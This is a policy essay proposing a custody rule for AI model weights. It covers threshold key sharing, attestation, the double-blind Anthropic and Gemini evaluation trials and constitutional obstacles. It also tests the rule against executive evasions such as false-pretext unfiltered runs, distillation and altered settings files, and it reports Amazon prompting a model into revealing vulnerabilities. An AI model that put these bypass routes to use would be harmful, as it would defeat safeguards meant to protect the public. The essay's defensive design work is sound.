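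Suppose a chief executive wants a private copy of a model that runs without filters or logs. He has an engineer build a software image that leaves them out and add its fingerprint to the approved list. The chips correctly identify the new software, the verifier finds it on the list, and the broker releases the key. The key-release log shows an ordinary release. Similarly, an adviser can write himself a cheque from a client's account, and it will clear if the bank has his signature on file. The chief executive may not even need the new image, since the company also runs the key-management service and somebody there may be able to read the key.

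Cloud companies sell this arrangement as an advantage. Corvex (2026), which rents out AI processors, advertises "owner-controlled key custody" that shields weights even from the company whose machines they run on. CoreWeave, a larger rival, lets customers keep their keys in systems they already operate, and its staff can enter a customer's machines only when the customer authorises it for a particular purpose. A laboratory worried about spies at its cloud provider should want both protections. But the cloud provider is also the only other firm that could notice what the laboratory does with its weights, and these products stop it from seeing. An adviser would gain similar privacy if the teacher's bank agreed not to look at her account.

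According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's confidential AI service publishes a policy that anyone can verify, listing the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. An xAI employee changed a chatbot's prompt. If the chatbot had run on such a service, the employee would have had to change the published policy too, or the mismatch would have shown. Outsiders could have seen the change but could not have stopped it. The policy also covers only that service, so the developer could run the same weights elsewhere without a published policy.

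To restrain executives, a weights custodian would need to hold the decryption key, or enough of it to block a release. It would also have to approve the fingerprints of the software allowed to receive the key. If the laboratory wrote that list, the custodian would be no better than one that followed every transfer instruction from FTX's software. The verifier would have to report directly to the custodian, and nobody at the laboratory could be allowed to change these arrangements alone.

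None of this requires new cryptography. Polygon, a blockchain network, offers a crypto wallet that keeps users' keys inside protected hardware. It says that "independent organizations" operate the policies that govern the keys, and that no one party, including Polygon and its administrators, can use a customer's key. These are the company's own claims about its product, and a wallet's keys are tiny compared with a model, but the wallet does show a business choosing to put its key policy outside its own control.

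### Two of three

A single custodian could lose the key, as Prime Trust did, or could be bribed. Threshold approval spreads both risks among several parties. For example, the laboratory, the custodian and a regulator could each hold a share of a model's key, with any two shares enough to rebuild it. The key would then survive the loss of one share, and no holder could rebuild it alone.

The mathematics is school geometry. Suppose the key is 42. A person, or preferably a protected machine, picks a random slope, say 7, and draws a straight line that starts at 42 and rises by 7 at each step. The laboratory receives the line's height after one step, 49, the custodian its height after two steps, 56, and the regulator its height after three, 63.

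If the laboratory and the custodian combine their shares, they see the line rise by 7 in one step, so they go back one step from 49 and find 42. The laboratory and the regulator see a rise of 14 over two steps and reach the same answer. The laboratory alone knows only one point, and a line through one point can start anywhere, so its share is consistent with every possible key. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic based on remainders, which ensures that one share reveals nothing about the key.

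Suppose the laboratory wants to give 200 testers a new model with its filters on. It sends the custodian the software and its fingerprint, the custodian checks them, and the two approve the release. If the chief executive then wants the same model without filters or logs, that software will have a different fingerprint. The laboratory's share of the key does not unlock anything by itself, so he has to persuade the custodian or the regulator to approve.

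People can approve the software itself instead of approving every start. If the laboratory runs the testers' version on 500 machines, each machine with the right fingerprint can receive the key automatically. People would need to review only new software, new purposes and changes to the list of approved fingerprints.

A two-of-three rule is a sensible way to guard against losing a key, but it protects less well against an executive who already controls one of the shares, because he needs to win over only one of the two outsiders. The table gives results for three possible rules, using invented figures. It assumes that he has a 10 per cent chance of winning over each outsider, that each outsider is unavailable on 1 per cent of days, and that these events are independent.

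| Who must agree with the laboratory | Chance that he gets approval | Time for which nobody can approve anything |
|---|---|---|
| The custodian | 10 per cent | About 4 days a year |
| Either the custodian or the regulator | 19 per cent | About 1 day in 27 years |
| Both | 1 per cent | About 7 days a year |

Letting either outsider give consent nearly doubles his chances compared with having one custodian. Requiring both makes him far less likely to succeed, but causes a week's delay in a typical year. A law could use the easier rule for routine software and require both outsiders for a safeguard-free model, whose users can more easily wait. The assumption of independence matters most in the last row. If one politician can give orders to both the regulator and the custodian, requiring two signatures gives little more protection than requiring one.

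If any two of the three parties can unlock the model, the custodian and the regulator could do so without the laboratory, even though they are meant only to be able to refuse access. To prevent this, the key can be the sum of two numbers, one known to the laboratory and the other to both outsiders. The laboratory and either outsider can then rebuild the key, but the two outsiders cannot, because they hold the same number. The laboratory would have to protect its own number carefully, since an angry employee who destroyed every copy of it would make the model permanently unusable.

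Anyone who combines the shares sees the whole key and could copy it, so the shares have to be combined where nobody can see the result. OutLayer, a service connected to the NEAR blockchain, describes a system in which several independent computers jointly supply a master key that none of them ever assembles. They supply it only after the receiving hardware's attestation has been checked, and the key then stays in that hardware's protected memory. OutLayer says its own operators cannot obtain the key.

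### Two organisations that each had to approve

In 2024 Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) and OpenMined (a nonprofit that builds privacy software) ran a trial of a form of joint approval. The institute wanted to test a model without showing Anthropic its questions, and Anthropic wanted to keep its weights private.

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the procedure in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Each side kept its asset on its own server and published a fake version with the same format. A researcher used the fakes to write the test, then submitted the code with rules for what could go in, what could come out and how it could run. Staff at both organisations reviewed the code and signed it without seeing each other's asset. A shared log recorded each action.

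Once both had approved, the servers sent the real assets through encrypted channels to a protected machine at Microsoft. The machine ran the test, gave the results to the researcher who had started it, and shut down. Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that each party could approve or deny all the necessary computations.

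The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the assets, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that. At nearly 27 minutes per decision, 100 access grants would take about 45 hours, which is another reason to approve software in advance instead of approving each use.

The trial used stand-ins for real assets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, and the institute supplied five rows from a public set of biology questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not protect either organisation's real secrets. The trial did show that a company and a government body could agree on a computation and have a machine enforce the agreement.

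A later trial used a commercial model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced on 27 August that outside evaluators had used confidential questions to test a Gemini Flash Lite model from Google DeepMind. The evaluators included AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Code again ran only when both sides approved it. The party that had rented the machine could switch it off but had no other special power over it.

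The approving party has to read the other party's code, which a laboratory may regard as a trade secret. The 2026 trial's design lets each side black out parts of its code if the protected machine can verify that the hidden parts use only operations from a fixed list, none of which can send data out. A weights custodian could use the same method to approve software without learning how a laboratory's best model works. But some of Gemini's software used operations outside the list, and rewriting it would have taken too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted that it could not inspect everything.

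Google also had an unusually strong position because the test ran in its cloud and its own services signed and checked the attestation. Trask and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, concede that this increases the trust others must place in the company. That is tolerable here because Google had little reason to steal the test questions. But if the purpose were to restrain Google's executives, the evidence would come from the company being examined, as it did when SEC examiners obtained DTC's records from Madoff.

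In both trials, the controls applied only to a copy of the model. While the institute's staff were considering the code in 2024, nothing prevented Anthropic from running the same model on another machine, and Google kept its own Gemini weights throughout. Beers and Toner note that in OpenMined's projects the owner of a model could refuse any question, and they suggest laws to make companies accept important research. A weights custodian would need a different law, one that barred the owner from using its model without an outsider's consent.

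### Locks that nobody has built yet

The machine in the Gemini trial had one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-parameter model would need at least 13 H100s just to hold its weights at one byte per weight, or 25 at two bytes. Running it would in practice take more, and training takes thousands. Trask and colleagues name protected clusters of many machines as the next milestone, so the method has not yet been run on models as large as the ones that worry people most.

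Other proposals, known as model locking, would tie a model to particular processors so that a copy moved anywhere else does not run. In one form, the weights stay encrypted with keys that exist only inside approved chips. The broker in NVIDIA's scheme decides whether to give permission each time a machine starts, whereas a locked model's permission is part of the chip. Locking would make a stolen file nearly useless, but it would not hinder an executive who had access to the approved chips, unless somebody else decided which chips to approve and what software they could run.

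Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, list model locking among the ways governments could enforce a pause in AI development. They say some of these mechanisms are not ready for use, particularly those that require changes to hardware.

The secure weight module would be a sealed, tamper-resistant device that holds the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks work that could make AI more secure, drawing on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. It ranks developing the module, which it describes as a task to "design and build", eighth in importance. Wider use of confidential computing to protect weights, code and data ranks fourth.

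Banks already keep crypto keys in sealed devices that sign transfers internally and never reveal the key, so staff can use a key without being able to copy it. Weights are much harder to protect this way. Signing a transfer is a small calculation on a 32-byte number, but running a model means reading much of a one-terabyte file again and again. A module that never released the weights would have to contain the processors that run the model, which would make it closer to a supercomputer. A smaller module could hold only the decryption key, but then other machines would have to protect the weights.

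A whole building could serve as the module. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on 4 August 2026, proposes data centres designed only to run trained models and protected at the highest level of RAND's five-level scale. The design divides the building's systems into strictly separate parts and connects some of them with data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most sensitive components and the communication rules between the parts.

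Such a building could make copying very slow. A 1,000-word answer is about 6 kilobytes, so a thief who could get data out only as answers would need about 170 million of them to copy one terabyte. Fixed software would also prevent anyone from quietly turning off a filter or retraining the model there.

RAND acknowledges that the limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access that protect the centres also rule them out for many purposes. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also says builders could start today with proven technology, but it advises beginning detailed design and prototyping.

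RAND's design is meant to defend against the most capable foreign states. If the laboratory ran the centre, the laboratory's executives would still control it, and if a custodian ran it, the custodian would have a working model. Splitting the roles might avoid both problems. The custodian could run the building and approve its software, while the laboratory kept a share of the key, so that neither could start the model alone.

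The centres would also leave out the clusters where researchers train and alter models, and where an executive would plant a hidden loyalty. A custodian would need to protect thousands of linked processors there without stopping work that changes every day. In its announcement for the last quarter of 2026, CoreWeave was still planning to extend confidential computing across linked processors, including those in eight-GPU machines.

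## A custody rule drafted for model weights

No legislature or regulator appears to have proposed an outside custodian for model weights, so the rule described here is hypothetical. It applies each duty in the SEC's custody rule to an AI laboratory. It assumes that protected machines can keep their operators from reading the weights. Engineers have shown this on single machines but not on the largest clusters, so a real law would probably have to phase its duties in.

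### The duties side by side

| Duty | Finance rule | Counterpart for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Custody | An adviser has custody if he holds client assets or has authority to obtain them | A laboratory has custody of a model if anyone who works there can make an access grant, or order one |
| Custodian | A bank, broker or similar institution holds the assets | A licensed outside body holds part of each decryption key and approves the software that may receive it |
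| Segregation | Client assets stay apart from everyone else's | Each model has its own keys. The laboratory keeps no readable copy outside protected machines, and the custodian cannot run any model |
| Statements | The custodian reports to each client at least every quarter | The custodian sends a monthly list of grants, refusals and changes to the approved software, and the laboratory cannot edit it |
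| Surprise examination | An accountant checks the assets once a year, on a date she picks | An examiner checks the key-release log and the stored weights at least twice a year, on dates she picks |
| Discrepancy notice | The accountant tells the SEC within one business day | The examiner or custodian tells the regulator within an hour |
| Control report | Only a custodian that is the adviser, or related to him, needs one | Every custodian needs one every year |

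The SEC custody rule counts the power to take assets as custody, but not the power to trade them. A rule for model weights needs a similar distinction, or researchers would need permission for everything they do.

The draft leaves training, testing and ordinary use alone as long as they happen on protected machines running approved software. The laboratory would need the custodian's consent to do any of the following:

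- let readable weights leave the protected machines
- run a model on software without its usual filters or logs
- add or remove anyone who can make access grants
- reserve a model, or more than a set share of the laboratory's computing power, for one person or team

The last item addresses Forethought's worry about a chief executive who demands sole use of the newest system. The approved software could enforce the limit. FTX also limited Alameda's borrowing, but Bankman-Fried could get the limit raised.

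The custodian would check that the right people had signed, that the software matched its description and that the law allowed the stated purpose. It could not refuse a request because it thought the research was foolish. The teacher's bank likewise sells her shares without asking whether the sale is wise. As a result, the custodian would sometimes approve a request with a false purpose, just as the bank cleared the cheque for a roof repair that never happened.

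### Who takes the client's place

The teacher recognised the false entry because it concerned her own roof. Nobody has the same relationship to a laboratory's weights, because the laboratory owns them, the public bears the risk, and only a few insiders know what a particular grant was for.

Directors are the obvious people to receive the statements, since they can dismiss a chief executive, but how far they depend on him varies by company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose "financially disinterested" trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. A company run by the seven founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic's trust-elected directors could therefore read an alarming statement without fearing for their seats, while Meta's directors depend on Mark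 Zuckerberg's votes to keep theirs.

The public has the strongest claim to know but is least able to use the details, and publishing a full statement would show thieves which machines run which models. A regulator could read the statement in confidence and has the power to act, but it might not know enough about the research to notice that a stated purpose was false.

The draft therefore sends the same statement to a regulator, in place of the client, and to directors who do not work for the company. Those directors would have to meet the test that the 2003 custody rule set for a client's representative, which excluded anyone with recent business ties to the adviser. The public would get a quarterly count of grants and refusals in each category.

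People named in a grant would also receive the entries that concern them. Suppose the March statement records that an engineer ran a model without safeguards for 40 hours to test it for an outside evaluator. She replies that she ran it for six, and the evaluator confirms that it requested only six. Someone else used her name for the other 34 hours. Her reply should go directly to the examiner, because her job may depend on that person.

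### Which copies the rule covers

Lawmakers have often tried to identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain how this can fail in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. California's SB 1047 would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold.

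Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the developer, for example once its yearly spending on AI research passes a set amount. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier. This approach suits custody because an executive who wants a private model may be satisfied with a small one.

The draft covers every model such a developer trains, from the first checkpoint. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them. A rule that began at release would not cover the months when only a few people had access to the newest model.

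Covering checkpoints requires little key storage. A training run that saves a two-terabyte checkpoint every hour for 90 days produces 2,160 checkpoints, or about 4.3 petabytes. If each checkpoint has its own 32-byte key, the keys take up about 69 kilobytes in total.

A fine-tuned copy would get its own entry and inherit its parent's restrictions. The rule would also have to cover adapters, which are small files of changes applied to a model as it runs. An adapter can remove a model's refusals without altering the original weights, so the approved list should include fingerprints of the weights, any adapters and the software. Developers update their weights almost every week (Ball, 2025, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*), so the training software would have to register new versions automatically.

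The regulator could exempt models clearly weaker than ones anybody can download, so that the custodian wouldn't have to guard thousands of minor experiments. A developer that wanted to publish a covered model's weights would need a separate procedure, since publication gives everyone access.

The rule would work properly only for models whose training starts after the law takes effect. A laboratory could list its copies of older models and delete the spare ones, but no examiner could confirm that the laboratory had found every copy. This gap should matter less as newer models overtake the old ones.

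### A surprise examination of weights

Suppose an examiner picks 2 a.m. on 3 March to check. She gets the key-release log from the custodian, because SEC examiners once relied on Madoff for records they could have requested from the depository. The log contains 60,000 releases since her last visit. Each entry has a serial number, the time, the machine, and the fingerprints of the software and weights.

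A program compares all 60,000 entries with the list in force at each release and looks for missing serial numbers. The teacher's accountant had to sample clients, but the program can check every entry with almost no effort. The examiner then writes to 200 of the people named in grants and asks what they did and why.

She must also check whether the stored weights are intact. When the laboratory saves a checkpoint, the protected machine splits the encrypted file into one-megabyte blocks and calculates a 32-byte fingerprint for each. It then combines the fingerprints in pairs and calculates a new fingerprint for each pair, repeating this until one is left. The custodian records that final fingerprint.

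A two-terabyte file has about two million blocks, which take 21 rounds of pairing. The examiner chooses 460 blocks at random. The laboratory sends her each block with the 21 other fingerprints she needs to recalculate the final one. If anyone has changed a block, her result will not match the custodian's record. If 1 per cent of the blocks have changed, a sample of 460 will miss them all about one time in a hundred. The blocks she receives are scrambled, so she learns nothing about the model.

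Retraining usually changes weights throughout a file, so the sample would almost certainly reveal it, but a change to only a few blocks could go undetected. For models in daily use, the examiner should therefore have a protected machine check the whole file, which takes a few minutes if the storage is fast enough.

An intact file is useless if nobody can unlock it, as Prime Trust's customers learned. The examiner therefore asks the laboratory and the custodian to release the key for one old checkpoint. A protected machine runs the checkpoint on a fixed set of questions, and she compares the answers with those it gave when the laboratory registered it.

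These checks can't rule out a second copy, because copying a file doesn't change it. But she can look for the hardware needed to run one, since a trillion-parameter model takes at least 13 H100 processors. She compares the laboratory's invoices for processors and rented computing with the machines that have sent attestations. If the laboratory has paid for 500 processors that have never sent an attestation, it has to explain what they do. She would still miss an unused copy on a drive in somebody's desk.

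The table's deadline is one hour because a thief can copy weights quickly. Discrepancies would include a release to unapproved software, a gap in the log, an unexplained change to the weights, or a grant that the named person does not recognise. The custodian would stop releasing keys to the software involved and leave the laboratory's other work running.

For the yearly control report, an accountant would test the custodian itself, for example by submitting a request with an unapproved fingerprint to see whether the custodian refuses it. Even an independent custodian would need this report, because no central institution like DTC keeps a second record of who has unlocked a model.

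### Candidates for the job

| Candidate | Skill | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | High. It already runs the machines and key services | Poor. It may invest in the laboratory, sell its models and compete with it |
| Trust company | Good with keys, but little experience of judging AI software | Good, if no laboratory is a major customer |
| Non-profit evaluator | Good at judging models, but little experience of guarding keys | Fair. It has no shares to protect but relies on laboratories for access |
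| Government body | Varies by country and agency | Strong against the laboratory, weak against politicians |

The cloud companies' investments weaken their case as independent custodians. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). At the offering price, these stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. Neither company's shares carry a vote on ordinary matters.

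The SEC's related-person test presumes control at 25 per cent of the votes, and Amazon and Google are well below that. Amazon also holds notes that it can convert into shares, subject to a cap, but if it converted all of them, it would own 23.6 per cent of the company and still have no votes.

The rule also recognises control through a contract. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and $121.3 billion with Google, however much computing it uses. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can also tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. These terms give the two companies leverage, but probably not the power to direct Anthropic's management, which the SEC's definition requires.

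Amazon would therefore probably count as an independent custodian of Claude, which is the wrong result. Sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces made up about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Amazon also sells its own Nova models to some of the same customers. Refusing a grant might reduce the value of its own shares, and examining Anthropic's software might teach it something useful to its own developers. Anthropic's prospectus describes these conflicts as "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

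Microsoft's larger stake in OpenAI might make it a related person, and Google would plainly be a self-custodian of Gemini.

The test for a client's representative works better here because it covers business ties as well as control. It would exclude all these companies as custodians for the laboratories they invest in. They could still own the buildings and machines, provided they had no part in approving access.

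Anthropic's trust would have the opposite problem. Its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, but their power to elect most of the board would probably make them related persons. The trust should therefore not hold the keys, though it is suited to choosing the directors who read the statements.

Trust companies know how to guard keys, although Prime Trust's failure is a reason to audit them every year and to test the keys. But a trust company would struggle to tell whether 10,000 lines of new software contained a way to copy the weights. METR or a similar evaluator could judge that, but few evaluators have ever run a service day and night.

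To organise outside bodies like these, Ball suggests that the government authorise several private organisations to oversee AI developers. These organisations would compete on cost and method. Developers that opted in would receive protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse. Ball includes safeguards against overseers winning business by asking less of developers.

That race is a bigger danger for custody, because a laboratory's executives would be choosing the body that is supposed to refuse them. Under the draft rule, the regulator licenses custodians, assigns them to laboratories and pays them from a levy on all covered developers. A laboratory cannot dismiss its custodian, and the custodian cannot delegate its duties to the laboratory, the way HSBC's Luxembourg company delegated its duties to Madoff.

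No candidate has every skill, so each laboratory would have two custodians, a trust company and a technical non-profit. Both would have to approve new software and any request that needs consent. Once both had approved a piece of software, either could release keys to it, so a failure at one would not halt the laboratory. Unlocking a model would also require the laboratory's own secret number, so the custodians could not do it by themselves.

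### What Congress would have to pass

The SEC could not adopt this rule, because its custody powers cover only investment advisers and their clients' assets.

Export controls also fall short, although the government has used them on AI models. They govern what reaches foreign countries and foreign nationals, so they do not cover an American chief executive who runs a model without safeguards at his office in California.

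A laboratory could sign a custody contract voluntarily, but its next chief executive could decline to renew it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that new federal restrictions on AI models would need an act of Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher also warn that agency procedures may be too slow for AI. A custody statute should therefore set out the main duties and let the regulator update details such as spending thresholds and permitted purposes.

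A custody rule for model weights would have to define which developers it covers, require them to encrypt checkpoints from the start, and make it an offence to keep a readable copy elsewhere. It would also have to give examiners a right of entry and protect employees who answer examiners' letters.

Developers might argue that the law restricts their speech. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They discuss a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged the requirement that he get an export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. The courts treated the code that programmers read as speech, but did not extend this to the code that machines execute. The case never reached the Supreme Court and does not bind other courts. The argument would be strongest for a developer that wanted to publish its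 weights, so any refusal to allow publication should come quickly and be open to prompt appeal.

Mark and Scher consider due process a minor obstacle, as long as the law defines what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A custody rule would therefore need deadlines. Custodians might have two working days to decide on ordinary software and ten on a model without safeguards, and they would have to give written reasons for any refusal.

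The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for property it takes. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, and in 2015 it applied the payment requirement to a federal programme that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop. A law requiring laboratories to deposit readable weights with the government would resemble the raisin programme. Under the draft, by contrast, the laboratory keeps its files and revenue, and each custodian holds a number that is useless alone. A developer could still sue if a refusal shut down its main product.

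Unannounced visits could be challenged as unreasonable searches. In another 2015 case, the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that let police inspect hotel registers on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to seek a neutral ruling before complying. A judge could approve an examiner's visit without telling the laboratory. The examiner would get much of her evidence from the custodians anyway.

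Finally, private custodians would exercise public power. In 2025 the Supreme Court let a private corporation help run a federal fund for telephone and internet services because the Federal Communications Commission kept control of the decisions. The AI regulator would therefore probably need authority to overrule the custodians, which would give a president who controls the regulator a way to influence them.

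### The June 2026 directive and the custodian's own power

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary programme for the government to see advanced models before release. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter suspending all foreign nationals' access to the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

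Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. According to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, the Wall Street Journal traced the order partly to Amazon. Amazon's researchers had reportedly used a series of prompts to get the model to reveal security vulnerabilities, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to officials. Amazon may have been acting responsibly, but it was also Anthropic's investor, host and competitor, so outsiders could not easily judge its motives. They would have the same difficulty judging any refusal Amazon made as a custodian.

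The directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so the government was already deciding who inside a lab could use a model, though only by nationality. When Anthropic cut off its customers, it asked Amazon's cloud division to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reported.

On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls. Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Mythos 5 returned only to selected American organisations after government approval. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited until July for approval to release the model widely.

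The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a statute. The think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but it worries that secret rules invite abuse. For example, a government could give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, similarly criticises the use of a classified threshold. It contrasts this with the European Union's AI Office, whose powers to evaluate models are set out in published law.

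A custodian could make all this worse. A government that wanted to shut down a laboratory's model could write to the custodian, whose job is to refuse access, and would not need the laboratory's cooperation. The custodian's staff could also abuse their position on their own, by delaying a laboratory's launch to help a rival or demanding favours in return for a signature. The less executives can do alone, the more power they give up to anyone whose agreement they need.

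The June directive shows that the government could already block a model with a letter. A custody law could improve on that by requiring any order to the custodians to be in writing, give reasons and expire after, say, 14 days unless a court extends it. The quarterly public count would include these orders. The Center for American Progress wants similar limits on any restriction of a model, including disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. It regards two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts.

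These limits depend on someone enforcing them. RUSI notes that Microsoft has promised its European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend their services. The statute could require custodians to sue when an order appears to exceed the law, and the levy could cover their legal fees. Custodians without government contracts would have less to lose by suing.

Unlike blocking a model, seizing it for use would require a government to have the whole key. The June events are a good reason to give the regulator no part of it. The regulator could overturn a custodian's refusal, subject to appeal, but it could not supply the laboratory's number or a custodian's. Even together, the two custodians could not unlock the model for the government unless someone at the laboratory agreed.

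The weights would still be stored in known buildings, and a president who ignored the courts could send agents to all of them. He could also threaten the custodians' staff, who would be easier to find than a laboratory's many engineers. Using custodians in different states, or even in an allied country, might slow him down, though a foreign custodian would bring its own government into the arrangement.

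The objection is strongest against a single custodian run by the executive branch, so the draft avoids one. It is weaker against the draft itself, because the danger Forethought describes includes a head of state and a laboratory's chief executive working together. Today those two could arrange a private copy of a model without asking anyone else. Under the draft, they would also have to persuade two organisations that neither of them chose.

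## The drafted rule tested against ways executives could gain access

Suppose Congress has passed the draft rule, and the chief executive of a large laboratory wants private use of its newest model. Almost everyone he deals with works for him, except the two custodians, a trust company and a technical non-profit. He cannot unlock the model without at least one of them, and both must approve any new software that receives its key. He could plausibly try to gain access in six ways.

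### Ordering an engineer to copy the weights

The simplest way for an executive to gain access is to tell an engineer to copy the model to a drive. Under the draft she can't, because the stored weights are encrypted, the readable version exists only in the memory of protected machines, and she has no login to those machines. She could write a program that saves the weights as it runs, but the program would have a new fingerprint and the custodians would refuse it. The refusal would appear in the monthly statement to the regulator and the outside directors, so the chief executive could lose his job even if the attempt failed.

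The closest parallel in finance is Sam Bankman-Fried telling Caroline Ellison to repay Alameda's lenders with FTX customers' money. Alameda could take the money because nobody outside the FTX group had to approve it.

The rule would not cover copies of models that the laboratory trained before the law took effect. It is also weaker where the laboratory owns the building, because attackers with physical access can sometimes defeat the protected chips. An executive at Google, Meta or xAI could give a trusted team weeks alone with one of the company's own machines. Congress could require an outside firm to run the buildings that house the newest models, but that would be expensive for companies that have already built their own.

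### Running a model without safeguards on approved machines

Laboratories usually wait until late in a model's training to teach it to refuse harmful requests, so before then most new models will help with almost anything. Laboratories also make versions without safeguards for testing.

The draft would stop the chief executive from secretly running the model without filters or logs, because both custodians must approve software that lacks them. It would probably not stop him from doing so under a false pretext. Suppose he asks for 40 hours to test whether the model can find weaknesses in the company's own network. The custodians agree because the purpose is lawful and the signatures are in order. He then spends ten of those hours using the model to search a copy of a rival's software, and leaves with a list of its flaws.

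The closest case in finance is the adviser Charles Ganz, who allegedly stole from a client even though an independent custodian held the assets. At the laboratory, the examiner would write to the people named in the grant, but if the chief executive had named only himself and a loyal assistant, nobody would contradict the record.

It would also help if each request named someone outside the laboratory who had asked for the test or would receive the results, and if the software accepted only a file of questions that the custodians had already seen. The second condition would prevent the ten stolen hours, but it would hamper honest testers, who often choose their next question after reading the last answer.

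### Training or distilling a new model outside custody

The chief executive could bypass the custodians by training another model, but training a leading one in secret would be difficult. If a run takes 10^26 calculations, the threshold in California's vetoed bill, and an H100 processor performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, the run would need about 30,000 processors for 96 days. An examiner who compared the laboratory's invoices with its list of protected machines would almost certainly notice the extra processors.

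Distillation is much cheaper and would not require the weights. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes it as training a smaller model to replicate the behaviour of a more sophisticated one, and says the leading laboratories keep even their older models closed partly because they fear it. The chief executive could have the approved model, with its filters on, answer a million questions at 1,000 words each. The answers would take up about 6 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

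If training the smaller model on them took 10^24 calculations, he would need 1,000 processors for about 29 days. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per processor, this would cost about $1.4 million. If a friend paid the bill, the laboratory would have no invoice for the examiner to find. The logs would show a million questions from one account, which the draft should treat as a discrepancy when the account belongs to an employee.

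He might not bother to distil. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. An executive who wants a private model without safeguards can download one and train the refusals out of it. Custody could deny him only his own laboratory's lead. A four-month lead is a modest advantage, but the advantage would be much larger if one laboratory pulled far ahead, as Forethought fears.

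Albert Atkinson's case is the closest parallel in finance. He told the SEC that he held no client assets, and the SEC could not inspect his advisory business to find out otherwise. The AI examiner could inspect the laboratory but would have no power to inspect the chief executive's friends.

### Rewriting the approved list

To exempt Alameda, Bankman-Fried needed only programmers who would follow his orders. Under the draft rule, the custodians keep the list of approved software, so an engineer cannot add to it.

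But a fingerprint may not cover everything that determines what the software does. Suppose the approved software looks up each user in a settings file to decide which filters to apply, and an engineer changes the chief executive's entry to "none". The program hasn't changed, so its fingerprint still matches, the key broker releases the key, and the model answers the chief executive without filters. Alameda's ability to run a negative balance on FTX was also a setting on one account.

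The custodians would therefore have to fingerprint every file that can change who is filtered or logged, and the software would have to refuse to start if any of them had changed. Large systems may read hundreds of such files, and a reviewer could overlook one. The examiner can look for an exemption more directly by sending the same forbidden request through the chief executive's account and an ordinary one, and checking whether only one gets an answer. John Ray's team made a similar comparison between Alameda's settings and those of ordinary accounts, but only after FTX had collapsed.

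### Claiming an emergency

A chief executive could tell the custodians at 11 p.m. on a Saturday that hackers are inside the laboratory's network, and that he needs the newest model without filters to work out what they are doing. He may be telling the truth, in which case the ten working days that the draft allows for such a request would be too long.

Most emergencies call for less access, so the laboratory should be able to switch off a model, disconnect a data centre or cancel a key at any time without asking anyone. When it needs more access, either custodian could approve the request alone and would have to answer within an hour. Access would last 24 hours on a fixed number of protected machines, with logging on. The regulator and the outside directors would hear of it immediately, and an examiner would review it within five working days. The laboratory could use this procedure only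 once in 30 days.

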